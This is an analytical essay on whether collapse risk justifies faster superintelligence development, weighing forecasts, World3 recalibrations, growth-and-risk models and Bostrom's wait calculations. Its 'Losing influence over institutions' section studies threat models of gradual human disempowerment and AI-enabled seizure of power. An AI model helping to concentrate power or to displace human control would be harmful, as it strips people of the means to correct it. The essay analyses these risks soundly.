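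The larger difficulty is that old states may not be a fair sample. When a dynasty fell to a conqueror, its subjects might pay taxes to someone else and go on farming, so a state's lifespan doesn't show how long the production and institutions that keep people alive will last. The sources are also lopsided. Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026) reports Kemp's acknowledgement that 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record, and *The People's History of Collapse* points out that most surviving records come from the emperors, nobles and literate classes who had the most to lose.

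Kemp argues that people now live in a single global Goliath, which BookBrowse summarises as "precariously interdependent". Earlier collapses were regional, and survivors could often flee or trade with a neighbour. A global collapse would leave no neighbour, and some states now have nuclear weapons. But the modern world also has vaccines, worldwide grain markets and thousands of copies of its technical knowledge, which earlier states lacked. Past collapses are not enough to tell which differences matter more, because there has been only one global industrial economy and it has not collapsed.

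Suppose, for illustration, that states last 300 years on average. Each state then has about a 0.33% chance of failing in a given year, or nearly 10% over 30 years. Applying these figures to the whole world assumes that it behaves like one state. If global collapse requires dozens of large states to fail together, and they fail independently, the yearly chance is close to zero. If each failure causes the next, it could be 0.33% or higher. Kemp's data can help identify what makes a society fragile, but using it to estimate the risk of global collapse requires an assumption about how closely the world's parts are linked.

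Press headlines about *Goliath's Curse* included the phrases "Self-termination is most likely" and "a 1-in-3 Chance". Neither phrase specifies a time period, and a one-in-three chance is 4% a year over ten years but 0.5% a year if the period runs to 2100.

### The World3 model

The best-known dated forecasts of collapse come from World3, a computer model that MIT researchers built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It links population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution through feedback loops. For example, more factories allow more investment, which builds more factories. In the standard "business as usual" scenario, this growth uses up the easily extracted resources. Industry must then put more of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for farming, health, education and new factories. Food and industrial output fall, and eventually so does the population.

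Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with real data on ten variables, including population, food per person and pollution. For each variable, she checked whether the model's latest value was within 20% of the data and its latest rate of change within 50%, and she measured the error over the whole period. Then she counted how often each scenario came closest.

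| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome | Times closest to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptional technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology and new social priorities | High, stable welfare | 3 |

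The counts add up to more than ten because she credited every scenario in a tie. Two variables had no acceptable fit at all.

In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021), a plain-language account, Herrington calls the overall match a testament to the model's accuracy. The match is some evidence for the model. Critics have often dismissed *The Limits to Growth* because resources did not run out by 1990, but Herrington shows that the book never predicted this and that the turning points in all its published graphs come after 2000.

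However, all four scenarios matched most of the data fairly well, including the one without a collapse, because several of their curves hardly differ before 2020. Similarly, two models of a company's sales might both show growth of 3% a year until 2020, after which one shows continued growth and the other shows sales falling by half. Data up to 2019 would fit both equally well, so someone who thought the chance of a fall was 20% before seeing the data should still think so afterwards. A good fit before the turning point supports a model's account of growth, but its account of decline depends on assumptions that the data have not yet tested.

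The ranking of the scenarios is also fragile. Comprehensive technology ranked first on human welfare only because its rate of change differed from the data by 40%, within the 50% limit, while the next two scenarios differed by 62% and 67%. Herrington warns that another year's data could reverse this result. She concludes that growth in industry, food and welfare will probably halt within a decade or two, but that the data don't show whether a sharp or a moderate decline will follow. By collapse she means that later generations would be much worse off, and she says it does not mean extinction.

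Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model to fit about 50 years of data. They varied 35 of its parameters one at a time, kept whichever value gave the smallest total error, and repeated the process. The resulting error was 18% lower than that of the business-as-usual scenario. The recalibrated scenario again ended in collapse from resource depletion, some time between 2024 and 2030.

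With so many adjustable parameters, a better fit was almost guaranteed, and some of the fitted values are odd. The average lifetime of industrial capital went from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution takes effect went from 20 years to 116. The fraction of people taking part in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, although it can't exceed 1. The fit improved for population, industry and pollution but worsened for food, and the error for human welfare doubled. Some of the data are stand-ins, with carbon dioxide representing all pollution and fossil fuel consumption representing all non-renewable resources. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had already noted in an earlier recalibration, *Understanding Global Systems Today*, that the model's key assumptions about resources and pollution are hard to test with available data.

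Nebel and colleagues say the timing of the peak is unreliable. They also regard the World3 model as valid only while the curves are rising, because it holds economic and social relationships constant, and people would rearrange those relationships during a collapse. Despite these caveats, the blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* describes the recalibration as a tool for predicting the date of collapse. Nebel and colleagues did point to recent falls in human welfare and education as signs of a turning point. But those falls coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, and the United Nations Development Programme later projected a record high in its human development index for 2023.

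Economists also objected from the start to World3's lack of a price mechanism. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less of it, find more of it or replace it. Herrington replies that prices often leave out the damage from pollution and depletion, and that fossil fuels still receive subsidies worth 6.4% of world GDP, on a measure that includes uncharged damage. This reply shows that markets may correct too slowly, but not that they will fail by a particular decade.

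### Forecasts to 2100

Forecasters can at least estimate a probability. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants made their own estimates, then debated in teams and revised them. They were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

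The organisers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons at 4% and by AI at about 2%, while specialists in the two fields gave 8% and 12%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups ranked engineered diseases below AI and nuclear weapons. However, the organisers collected some of those estimates in a separate survey because they worried about spreading dangerous ideas.

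*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports minimal convergence between the experts and the superforecasters after months of argument. There are reasons to doubt both groups' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants complained that others on their teams made little effort. Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the organisers changed how they put the question to members of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

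In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025, and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so the check gives little reason to trust the 9% estimate more than the 20% one, or the reverse.

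Newer forecasts can look more alarming because they use a lower death threshold. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would. Each is about 2.5% a year, close to the annual risk implied by "a 50% chance of collapse within 30 years". But Covid-19 killed well over a million people in a year without civilisation collapsing. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and the tournament's threshold is about 800 times higher.

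### Deadlines that have already passed

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people that decade, but not hundreds of millions. The world's population has since more than doubled, and farmers produce more food per person than they did then.

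People who defend such warnings reply that a warning can prevent what it predicts, which is sometimes true. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. The defence is much weaker for Ehrlich. Better crops did most to avert the famines, and India had imported large amounts of high-yield wheat seed from Mexico in 1966, two years before his book. He had also said that no programme could prevent the deaths, so their prevention counts against his forecast even if his warning helped.

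The ozone case is also a problem for the collapse argument. If warnings lead governments to act in time, existing institutions can sometimes manage a shared danger, contrary to Nossal's second premise. Advocates who say that forecasts failed because the disasters were prevented should expect some future disasters to be prevented too, and lower their estimate of the hazard accordingly.

Failed predictions of collapse show that a confident expert with a plausible mechanism can be badly wrong about timing, usually by underestimating how people will adapt, though they don't show that the hazard is zero.

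### Counting AI's danger twice

Much of the danger in these estimates comes from AI itself. The experts' 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 includes catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and the risk of those is no reason to build it sooner. An advocate of building superintelligence soon would therefore be wrong to treat the full 20% as the risk of carrying on as we are.

Treating AI risk as independent of the other causes gives a rough estimate of the risk without AI. If the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is 80%, and the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 88%, the chance of avoiding all the others is 0.80/0.88, or 91%, which leaves a 9% risk. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 7%. The yearly hazards below cover the 78 years from 2022.

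| Estimate | Catastrophe by 2100 | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 0.29% |
| Experts, without AI | 9% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, without AI | 7% | 0.09% |

Most of the disagreement between the two groups disappears once AI is excluded. Subtracting the AI risk gives only an approximate figure, because the 20% is a median over experts of all kinds and the 12% is a median over AI experts. Nuclear specialists alone gave 8%, so the experts' figure without AI may be a few points too low. Still, using the total including AI would more than double the apparent danger of a delay, from 1.2% to 2.8% over ten years.

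Toby Ord's estimates follow the same pattern. *The Extinction Tournament* contrasts his total of about 16% with the tournament's much lower figures for extinction, although Ord's total covers every existential catastrophe, including permanent collapse. He puts the risk from AI alone at 10%, which leaves about 7% for all other causes over a century, or less than 0.1% a year.

Removing the category labelled "AI" from an estimate of collapse may not remove all the risk from AI. Samotsvety count one disaster under every heading it fits, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count as AI, biological weapons and war. Kemp also includes AI among the threats to his global Goliath. If an advocate cites rising tension between great powers as a reason for faster AI, any part of that tension that comes from the race to build AI counts against going faster. Harm from models that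 already exist is an exception, because delaying the next generation would not remove it.

### A range for the hazard without AI

The tournament's estimates imply a background hazard of about 0.1% a year for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The hazard of collapse could be lower, because such a catastrophe would not necessarily destroy most institutions. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but most of its kingdoms and towns survived. The hazard of collapse could also be higher, because linked crises might ruin production over decades without killing a tenth of humanity in any five-year period, forecasters might have overlooked a danger, or new weapons might raise the hazard over the century.

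There is no data on how large these corrections should be. If half of the catastrophes led to collapse and nothing else did, the risk of collapse would be 0.05% a year. If the risk were five times the tournament's figure, it would be 0.5% a year, or nearly a one-in-three chance by 2100. A defensible range for the risk of collapse without AI is therefore 0.05% to 0.5% a year, with the most plausible values around 0.1% to 0.2%.

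| Yearly hazard | Collapse during a ten-year delay | Collapse within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 2.3% (for comparison) | 21% | 50% |

The absence of a collapse since 1945 is some evidence against the 2.3% annual risk in the last row. At a constant 2.3%, the chance of reaching 2026 without a collapse would have been only 15%. It would have been 67% at 0.5% and 92% at 0.1%, so the absence of a collapse hardly helps to choose between values inside the range. An advocate of the higher figure can reply that the danger has grown recently, but must then identify something other than AI that has raised it.

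The chance that a collapse would be permanent is harder to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a collapse is permanent, so history is little help in estimating this chance. If one collapse in ten were permanent, the background hazard of permanent loss would be 0.005% to 0.05% a year. With AI's share removed in the same way, the tournament's extinction estimates come to about 0.008% a year for superforecasters and 0.04% for experts.

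## Checking whether faster AI would prevent collapse

Even a high risk of collapse justifies faster AI only if AI would reduce the risk and arrive in time to do so. Nossal expects AI to mediate decisions between governments. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could predict the consequences of world-scale decisions, help governments avoid war, and counter new biological weapons. Other advocates cite cheaper clean energy, better medicine and stronger defences against cyberattack. These remedies face different obstacles, only some of which smarter AI would remove.

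### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What existing models could do with wider use | What might need much more capable AI | What only governments can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | Speed up permits and grid planning | Invent far better batteries or reactors | An end to fossil fuel subsidies |
| Medicine | Suggest drugs and vaccines to test | Predict effects in people well enough to shorten trials | Money to supply poor countries |
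| Forecasts and advice | Summarise evidence and compare policies | Predict wars and political crises | Willingness to act on a warning |
| Negotiation | Draft compromises and help monitor treaties | Find deals that skilled diplomats miss | Willingness to sign and comply |
| Defence against pathogens | Spot outbreaks in health data | Design a treatment for an unfamiliar germ within days | Money for monitoring and rules for laboratories |
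| Defence against cyberattack | Find flaws in software and draft repairs | Rewrite old systems so that whole classes of flaw disappear | Security standards for hospitals and utilities |

Faster research helps little when other steps cause most of the delay. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine, partly because richer governments had bought up the early supply.

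Arms control has had both technical and political bottlenecks. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban all nuclear tests, partly because distant instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three, so the two countries banned tests everywhere except underground. Better detection might have resolved their disagreement over inspections. A worldwide network of sensors has since picked up every test North Korea announced, yet the comprehensive ban of 1996 is still not in force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

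A software patch does no good until someone installs it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted British hospitals and infected more than 200,000 computers, two months after Microsoft released a patch. Attackers can also use AI to look for flaws, so a more capable model helps defenders only if they fix the flaws it finds before attackers exploit them.

The case for developing superintelligence sooner depends on the third column, because wider use of existing models could provide the benefits in the second. The case is strongest for research problems such as batteries and vaccines, though people would still have to build and test each invention, and replacing a country's power plants takes decades. It is weakest where governments already know of measures they decline to take. An advocate can reply that governments need less political will to adopt a cheap technology, as happened with solar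 panels when their price fell.

### The time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general argument for speed that doesn't depend on AI solving any particular problem. It starts from the idea, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people can already destroy themselves but have not yet made themselves safe. The argument covers only existential catastrophe, which here means extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so a collapse from which people recover doesn't count.

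Suppose technology has to pass through three stages before the danger disappears, with yearly hazards of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%. At 20 years a stage, the hazards add up to 10%, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.10), or about 90%. At ten years a stage, the total halves to 5% and the chance of survival rises to about 95%. But over the first 20 years, the faster society accumulates a hazard of 4%, because it has already been through the most dangerous stage, while the slower society accumulates only 2%. People living in those 20 years could reasonably conclude that speed was making the world more dangerous, although it was lowering the total risk.

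Stopping technological progress for good at any stage makes catastrophe inevitable, because even a small hazard, if it stays constant, eventually causes one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The danger also has to end at some point, or nobody survives, however fast AI develops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth could end it, because safety is a luxury. A rich family hardly notices another $1,000 that may feed a poor one. Richer people also value their lives more highly, so they will give up more consumption to protect them, as Aschenbrenner explains for general readers in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress.

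In the model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, so consumption is C = Ax. They sacrifice the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and β is larger than α. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard if people go on consuming everything they can. If they halve x instead, they consume exactly as much as before, and the hazard falls to half its old level (2 × ¼).

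A society that balances consumption against safety in this way gives up no consumption at first, and its hazard rises with technology. Later it gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar one for inequality. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the value they get from one more dollar. Expected growth also helps, because a society that expects a better future will sacrifice more now to reach it.

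Some evidence suggests that societies put more into safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the rising share of spending that goes to health, and to a sharp increase in research on alternative energy. But people buy health care mainly for themselves, whereas preventing extinction benefits every country and every later generation. A paper from the Australian Treasury (2026) gives both of these wider benefits as reasons markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing it.

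The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year today, falling from around 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on at about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology leaps ten years ahead overnight, which raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If faster AI produced the leap but added a one-off 1.1% chance of existential catastrophe, the added risk would cancel the gain. The 0.1% is only a commonly cited figure, and if the background risk is lower, an even smaller risk from AI would cancel the gain.

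### When speed raises the total risk

Some commentators have drawn strong conclusions from this work. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* ends by warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", and *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, concludes that people must outrun risk because waiting does not remove it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim much less, and they deny that their result is an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

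The result can reverse if laws and safeguards improve steadily over time but don't respond to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A ÷ (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazards add up to a finite total and people may survive. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This resembles the worry that AI will advance faster than legislators can respond, and anyone who shares that worry can't also assume that regulation will keep up with faster AI.

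Transition risk also weakens the case for speed, because doing a dangerous experiment sooner does not make it safer. If going faster makes each experiment more dangerous, speed adds risk. In that case, according to passages that 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version, the safest growth rate may have an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the abstract that the safest rate "may easily be high".

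In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same distinction to AI models themselves. Slowing development keeps each risky model in use longer but doesn't change the risk of each advance to a stronger model, unless safety researchers use the extra time to reduce it.

A high peak in risk does not by itself make it unwise to speed through the danger, although a commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that it would if the peak were high enough, as it might be with AGI. In the three-stage example, raising the middle hazard from 0.3% to 3% would make speed more valuable, provided that people had to pass through that stage anyway and that hurrying did not make it more dangerous. Both conditions are disputed in the case of AGI.

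The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model. According to a forum post summarizing his paper, he pointed out that the danger in the model came from consumption, whereas the worst risks probably come from new technology, which a richer society might keep developing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model avoids this criticism because it has technology raising the hazard directly. The later model still depends on policymakers responding sensibly to danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

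### Using AI to help people agree

Nossal's remedy is better collective decisions, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a small part of it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might share, and a second predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). The members then criticise the group statement, and the system revises it.

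The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) dates them to April and May 2023. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time (50% would mean no preference). They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but sharing opinions alone did not bring people closer. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, the results held in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

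The Habermas Machine produced agreement without ignoring the minority. According to the Harvard summary, AI and human statements did not differ significantly in how well they included minority views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine's first statements weighted each side roughly in proportion to its size, and that its revised statements gave minorities more weight than their size alone would.

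An advantage of 56 to 44 is modest, and Tessler and colleagues see the main benefit as saving time and reaching more people. They built the system on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the experiments support wider use of existing models but provide little evidence about whether government needs more capable ones. Agreed statements on public questions are also weak evidence that AI could help two rivals disarm, because the participants had little at stake. Diplomats bargain over territory, money and weapons, and their governments can gain by breaking a promise.

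Later work has found other obstacles. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. That study did not test what the AI would have produced. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable statement may work against the free discussion he valued.

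The other limit is human attention. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives instead. This would save people time by taking them out of much of the discussion, and critics of AI in government fear AI replacing people in this way.

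### Losing influence over institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it, and they will then have less reason to do what people want. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape the laws and culture that people might otherwise have used to correct the economy.

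Oil states are a partial precedent. Their governments need little tax from their citizens, and many are less accountable to them than other governments are. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Pensioners are a better counterexample, since they have great political influence in many democracies although they neither work nor fight. However, workers have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to retire one day, and that protection would weaken if employers needed hardly anyone. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly it would operate.

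It would also undermine the idea that richer societies buy more safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats that idea as describing an economy that humans still control. If AI ran the economy with values that had become fixed before anyone noticed a danger, spending might never shift towards safety.

Power could also pass to a small group of people. Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners failed to take power in Moscow partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check, and faster development would leave legislators less time to create new ones.

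### Institutions too weak to manage AI

If Nossal is right that existing institutions can't manage climate change or arms races, those same institutions would have to manage the arrival of superintelligence before it could rescue them. Weaker institutions make the rescue more necessary but also less likely to go well. The forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI?* similarly argues that Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* relies on a degree of global cooperation that people have rarely achieved on issues with far lower stakes. Growing richer may not solve the problem either. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, observed that fear of conquest can drive states to acquire dangerous technology however much their citizens consume.

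The usual reply is that an agreement on AI may need far fewer actors than one on climate change. Nearly all people, in almost 200 countries, cause some greenhouse gas emissions. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, most of them in the United States and China, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The ozone treaty had a similar advantage, because a few chemical companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons.

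Economic theory gives the reply some support. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that choose between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation and binding commitments can improve the outcome in some cases, but consolidation also makes concentrated power more likely.

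Even a small number of participants may fail to agree. The nuclear arms race had two main participants, and by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. They later negotiated deep cuts, which shows that hostile governments can limit a technology they both fear, but this took decades. The number of actors who could build dangerous AI will also grow as chips get cheaper and methods spread.

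The reply supports pacing at least as much as it supports speed. If a few companies and governments can agree on how to launch superintelligence safely, they can probably also agree to launch it later. An advocate of speed who relies on the small number of actors has to explain why they could agree on a safe launch but not on a later one.

### Protective technologies first

An alternative to changing the pace of all technology is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means speeding up technologies that protect people and delaying those that endanger them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may well reduce risk more than changing the overall pace would. Their example is supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens.

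The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how soon they arrive. Suppose a new kind of biological attack becomes possible in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen, which leaves people exposed for five years. If all research went 25% faster, the attack would become possible in eight years and the defence in twelve, and people would still be exposed for four. Bringing only the defence forward by five years, or delaying only the attack by five, would remove the exposure. With AI, this would mean prioritising alignment research, treaty verification and software repair over training more capable frontier models.

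Sorting technologies in this way is difficult because many serve both purposes. A model that understands viruses well enough to design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus. Delaying one technology can also increase the use of a worse one. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, which did not reduce demand for electricity, so delaying reactors meant burning more coal. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* supports advancing beneficial AI alongside safeguards, but warns that a global pause would make stagnation more likely. But much of the protective work doesn't require a pause. Governments could use existing models now and pay for disease monitoring in wastewater and repairs to hospital software, whatever they decided about the next models.

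## Counting what delay costs people now alive

Even if civilisation never collapses, almost everyone now alive will die within a century, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's people. The most plausible yearly risk of collapse, 0.1% to 0.2%, is much smaller. If superintelligence could cure ageing, many people would die waiting for it, which is why Bostrom compares launching it to surgery for a fatal disease. He calculates how long it would still be worth waiting despite those deaths.

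He takes the person-affecting view, so the calculation leaves out future generations. In reply to critics, he said he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but it may be one component of a more plausible mixture of views. He also sets aside exotic possibilities, such as people living in a computer simulation.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the calculation has only two options, an immediate launch or none at all. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would lower everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises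 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general condition that Bostrom gives is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence, m₁ is that chance after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. When the yearly chance of dying is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The table gives the highest risk that would still be worth taking.

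| Life expectancy after launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% threshold depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%. It also falls if few people get the treatment, a possibility that a commenter raised on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper. If one person in a hundred lived another 1,400 years and everyone else 40, the average would be about 54 years and the threshold 25%. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. Another commenter feared that powerful people with obedient AI might hold everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying.

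### Waiting for safer AI

People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom assumes that the transition risk falls by a fixed fraction each year and calculates how long a wait would give people now alive the highest life expectancy.

| Safety progress a year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
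| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The second row has 31.4 years where the paper has 14.3, a misprint that a commenter found by reimplementing the model.

If the initial risk is 20% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best wait is only eight months. A full year of work would cut the risk to 18% and raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of one part in 40. But in the model one person in 40 dies during that year, so the gain and the loss almost cancel. If the initial risk is 50%, the first year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of one part in ten, and waiting remains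 worthwhile for 9.4 years.

By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. At this rate of progress, that is the best level at which to launch, however much higher the risk was at the start. Each year of safety work brings the risk closer to 19%, so the remaining wait shrinks. This answers a commenter's worry that someone who repeated the calculation every year would get the same wait each time and never launch.

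Waits are short when progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, and when progress is negligible, because waiting gains almost nothing. They are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but steady.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three cumulative adjustments. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a century from now count for about 5% as much as a year today. This favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries people might gain far more than the value of the near-term years they might lose.

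Next he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner. People who discount the future dislike waiting for the better life, so if it is enough of an improvement, discounting can even become a reason for speed.

The last adjustment is for caution. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. With the parameter he takes from health economics, doubling a person's remaining life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin would need a 60% chance of heads for the toss to be worth taking.

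| Model, at 10% safety progress a year | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy alone | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years |
| And a preference for caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even with the highest level of caution Bostrom tries, the waits are only 1.9 and 9.0 years.

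### How many people die during a short delay

The assumed death rate has a larger effect on the results for short waits. Bostrom assumes that a constant 2.5% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. The actual rate is 0.76%, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. His assumption therefore implies far more deaths during a delay of a few years than the actual rate does.

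At the actual death rate, a year's delay does as much good as harm if it raises the chance of a safe launch by 0.76% of its value, for instance from 80% to 80.6%. For that, safety work would have to cut a 20% risk by only 3% in a year, to 19.4%. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, the first year of delay does about three times as much good as harm. With a death rate of 0.8% to 0.9%, which allows for the ageing of people now alive, the best delay when the risk starts at 20% is about ten years instead of eight months.

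With the 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, the best wait shortens again, to about two years, because delay then postpones a better life as well as a longer one. Still, Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate makes an early launch look more attractive than his own count of daily deaths would.

### Building quickly and launching slowly

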